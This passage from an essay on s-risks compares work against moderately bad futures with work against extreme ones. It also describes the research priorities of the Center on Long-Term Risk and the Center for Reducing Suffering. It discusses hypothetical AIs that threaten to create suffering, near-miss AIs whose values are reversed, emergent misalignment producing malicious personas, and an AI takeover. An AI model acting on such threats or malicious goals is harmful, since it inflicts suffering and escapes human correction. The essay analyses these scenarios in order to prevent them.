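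The shared project always prevents an amount of suffering halfway between the other two, so it is a safe choice but never the best one. If the three severities are considered equally likely, deliberate infliction would contain 37,000 units on average. The project against it would prevent 0.37 units, compared with 0.23 for the shared project and 0.1 for the project against exploitation. Uncertainty about severity therefore favours work on the worst future, as long as the highest figure is a serious possibility.

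### Where the real candidates might fall

A future's rank depends on how much suffering it contains, not on anyone's motives. In the invented example, the cruellest future is also the worst, but that would change if exploitation caused 20,000 units of suffering, rather than 100, in 0.1 percent of all futures. Those futures would then be the worst 0.1 percent, and deliberate infliction would move into the rest of the worst 10 percent.

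Assigning real risks to these bands is a matter of judgement. Baumann describes his own scenarios as informed guesses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* also says that no specific path to catastrophe "stands out as particularly likely".

**Exploited digital minds.** A civilisation that spread through space would need an enormous amount of computation, and DiGiovanni suggests that it might force digital minds to do the work. Whether they suffered would depend on their design. Animals evolved to learn from pain, which Baumann takes as a sign that artificial systems might also learn more efficiently from negative signals. This risk is unlikely if painless minds are just as useful and easy to make, but if they cost more, some makers may not bother with them.

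Digital minds could also suffer inside simulations. A civilisation might simulate the evolution of life on other planets to predict how alien civilisations behave, and generations of simulated animals would experience hunger and predation. Preventing their suffering would take effort and could make the simulation less accurate. People might also run simulations for entertainment, just as Roman crowds watched gladiators fight.

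People could spread wild animal suffering by making other planets habitable and taking animals there, or by sending simple organisms from which animals might later evolve. DiGiovanni expects that, unless someone protected those animals, each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. The incentive to spread animals may be weak, because digital minds are probably cheaper to create and more productive. But people who value nature for its own sake might not accept a digital substitute.

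**Entrenched oppression.** A global dictatorship could become so secure that nobody could escape or reform it. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists this as a possible worst case, but it would be an s-risk only under further conditions, such as the regime spreading to other planets. A dictatorship confined to Earth could still be among the worst 10 percent of outcomes if most other futures are mild.

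**Sadistic or vengeful rulers.** A sadist with stable control of advanced technology could inflict suffering indefinitely. Vengeful rulers may be more likely, because the desire for revenge is much more common than sadism. DiGiovanni notes that many people believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and that hostility towards outsiders can strengthen this belief. The belief appears throughout history, so it may well persist. Dictators could also use extreme punishments to display their power.

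An AI in conflict with another AI might threaten to create suffering to get what it wants, even if it has no desire for suffering. Carrying out the threat would leave both sides worse off, so they would have good reason to reach a deal first. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of how they might fail. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60 percent of it. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may make this commitment before discovering that their demands are incompatible.

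Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with an arbitrary wrong goal probably wouldn't try to create it. But if an AI has learned goals about suffering, a single further error could make it try to increase suffering instead of reducing it. DiGiovanni calls this a near miss, since the AI narrowly misses its intended values. An AI that values conscious minds but misunderstands happiness could also create as many miserable minds as it can.

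The next table suggests what would place each risk in one band or the other:

| Risk | In the wider band if | In the worst 0.1 percent if |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited digital minds | Ordinary economic motives make it fairly likely, but most of the minds suffer only mildly | A civilisation uses the resources of many star systems to run minds in agony |
| Spread of wild animal suffering | Settlers take wildlife to a modest number of planets | Wildlife spreads to billions of planets, and few other futures are worse |
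| Entrenched oppression | The regime controls only Earth | The regime spreads through space and lasts for millions of years |
| Sadistic or vengeful rulers | Cruel punishment is common but reaches a limited population | A ruler creates vast numbers of victims in order to hurt them |
| Threats between AI systems | Conflict mostly destroys resources | An AI carries out a threat to create as much suffering as it can |
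| Near miss | People correct the error early, or the AI controls few resources | The AI devotes almost everything it controls to creating suffering |

The best reason to place deliberate cruelty further into the tail is that its perpetrators want suffering. A civilisation that causes suffering as a side effect has no reason to cause more than its other goals require, whereas a sadist or a near-miss AI might try to make every victim suffer as intensely as possible. But a civilisation may have far more resources than one cruel ruler. If exploitation affects a million times as many beings, each could suffer much less than a sadist's victims and the total would still be larger.

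Vivid examples can distort these judgements. Baumann warns of *availability bias*, the tendency to treat an example that comes easily to mind as more representative than it is. A torturer is easier to picture than an economy that runs on suffering software, so people may overestimate how much of the tail comes from deliberate cruelty.

### Which projects match which band

Moral advocacy mainly suits the 10 percent threshold. Much of the suffering in the worst 10 percent of outcomes would come from people who could avoid causing it but don't care enough. A moderate increase in concern could prevent a lot of it, especially where a humane alternative is easy to adopt. The same campaign would do much less to stop a sadist, who already knows that the victims are suffering.

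DiGiovanni argues that if better political institutions made compromise easier, even a minority of voters who care about powerless beings could prevent a large share of incidental and natural s-risks. When a reader asked Baumann what success might look like, he described a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises. His example of a compromise was cultivated meat, which reduces animal suffering while still giving meat eaters what they want.

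Research on AI conflict is a better match for the worst 0.1 percent, provided that large-scale threats belong there. One approach is to develop *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni gives two main examples:

- With a *surrogate goal*, an AI builds a successor that cares about a new goal slightly more than the original one. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor then has a reason to target the new goal. If the new goal is harmless, carrying out the threat does much less damage.
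- With *simulated conflict*, two AIs agree to bargain as they otherwise would. If they fail to reach a deal, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

Neither method requires the AIs to agree on what would be fair. Both also leave each side's demands unchanged, other things being equal, so they don't make conflict more likely or either side easier to exploit. In the invented example, they would make the future with deliberately inflicted suffering milder, but wouldn't necessarily make disputes rarer.

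DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use such methods anyway, which limits how much suffering the research can prevent. The concern is that people or early AIs will accidentally rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal.

Work on malevolent actors and near misses also targets futures that could be extremely severe. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies could protect their systems against hackers and strengthen internal checks and balances, so that no malevolent person gains unchecked control. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists related research questions, including which political systems are least likely to produce malevolent leaders and whether choosing officials by lot would help. For near misses, researchers can look for AI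 designs in which a small error is less likely to make the system promote suffering instead of preventing it.

Some projects reduce the risk in one band while increasing it in the other. Work on aligning AI with human values could prevent futures in which an indifferent AI exploits digital minds, but DiGiovanni warns that bringing AI values closer to human ones could also make near misses more likely. Suppose that, in the invented example, alignment work removes 5 percent of the suffering in the exploitation futures but raises the probability of deliberate infliction from 0.1 to 0.11 percent. It would prevent about 0.5 units of expected suffering and add 1, doing more harm than good. If deliberate infliction involved only 1,000 units of suffering, the same work would add just 0.1 units and would be worthwhile. Someone who considered only the worst 0.1 percent would count only the harm in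 both cases.

Moral advocacy has a similar problem, because an AI that has learned to care about more kinds of beings could cause more suffering if an error reversed its values. Advocacy could therefore increase suffering in the worst 0.1 percent of futures while reducing it across the worst 10 percent, though this doesn't show that advocacy is harmful overall.

Other projects plausibly help under both thresholds. Arguing against the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer could reduce everyday cruelty in punishment and make extreme revenge less likely. More cooperation between countries could slow technological races that lead to conflict, and stable democracies make it harder for malevolent people to take power.

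Cooperation between AI companies could help too. A company in a race has little incentive to pay for safety measures that matter only in unlikely worst cases and don't improve its system's usual performance. Companies that train their systems separately may also give them incompatible ways of bargaining. Agreements could address both problems, and would give people more time to consider how a spacefaring civilisation should treat digital minds.

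### What two s-risk organisations prioritise

The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering both want to prevent worst-case outcomes, but neither ties its plans for 2025 and 2026 to a percentage threshold.

The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on AI. At the start of 2025, its *2025 Plans* named three possible topics for its main experimental research. These were the personalities that AI models develop, how models behave in long interactions with each other, and whether AI assistants could help with research on strategy. By the end of the year, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, it had chosen model personalities and was also working on safe Pareto improvements.

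Its experimental work is about *personas*, sets of traits that tend to occur together in a language model. One motivation is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in many other situations. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that models sometimes turn malicious even after training on data that contain no bad behaviour, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences.

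The Center on Long-Term Risk is mainly concerned about the deliberate creation of suffering, and considers sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness especially dangerous traits. It argues that powerful AI systems with these traits could produce outcomes much worse than the destruction of everything valuable, so if an AI is misaligned, indifference would be better than malice. The organisation also chose to study model personas because it doesn't know how a catastrophe might happen and wants results that would be useful in many scenarios. Its *A case for model persona research* adds that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce existential risks as well as s-risks.

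The Center on Long-Term Risk announced in its *Summer Update 2026* (July 2026) that it would focus more narrowly on malevolent personas. Six of its eight summer research fellows were working on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader s-risk strategy. A shortage of researchers was slowing the work on safe Pareto improvements, so it planned a four-week online course for August to train potential recruits.

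These priorities would suit someone who focuses on the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes. They would also suit someone who puts the probability of malicious AI at several percent, which would place much of the risk in the worst 10 percent. The organisation's stated reasons are compatible with either view.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic plan* sets out a broader programme with three areas of research, which are s-risks, ethical views that give priority to suffering, and how to choose between ways of reducing suffering. It describes preventing worst-case futures as plausibly the most effective way to reduce suffering. But the Center remains agnostic about how best to influence transformative AI, because it is uncertain whether, when and in what form such AI will emerge. It therefore tries not to concentrate on one scenario, such as a rapid takeover by a single AI system, and cites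 psychological research suggesting that people tend to settle on a single focus too early.

The Center for Reducing Suffering also wants future people to be better able to reduce suffering than people are today, so it invests in a lasting community as well as in research. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists its plans for 2026, which include an introductory fellowship on s-risks, new research on s-risks and ethics, more community events and the publication of Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*. The organisation sought $200,000, enough to support the equivalent of three full-time staff, while the Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000.
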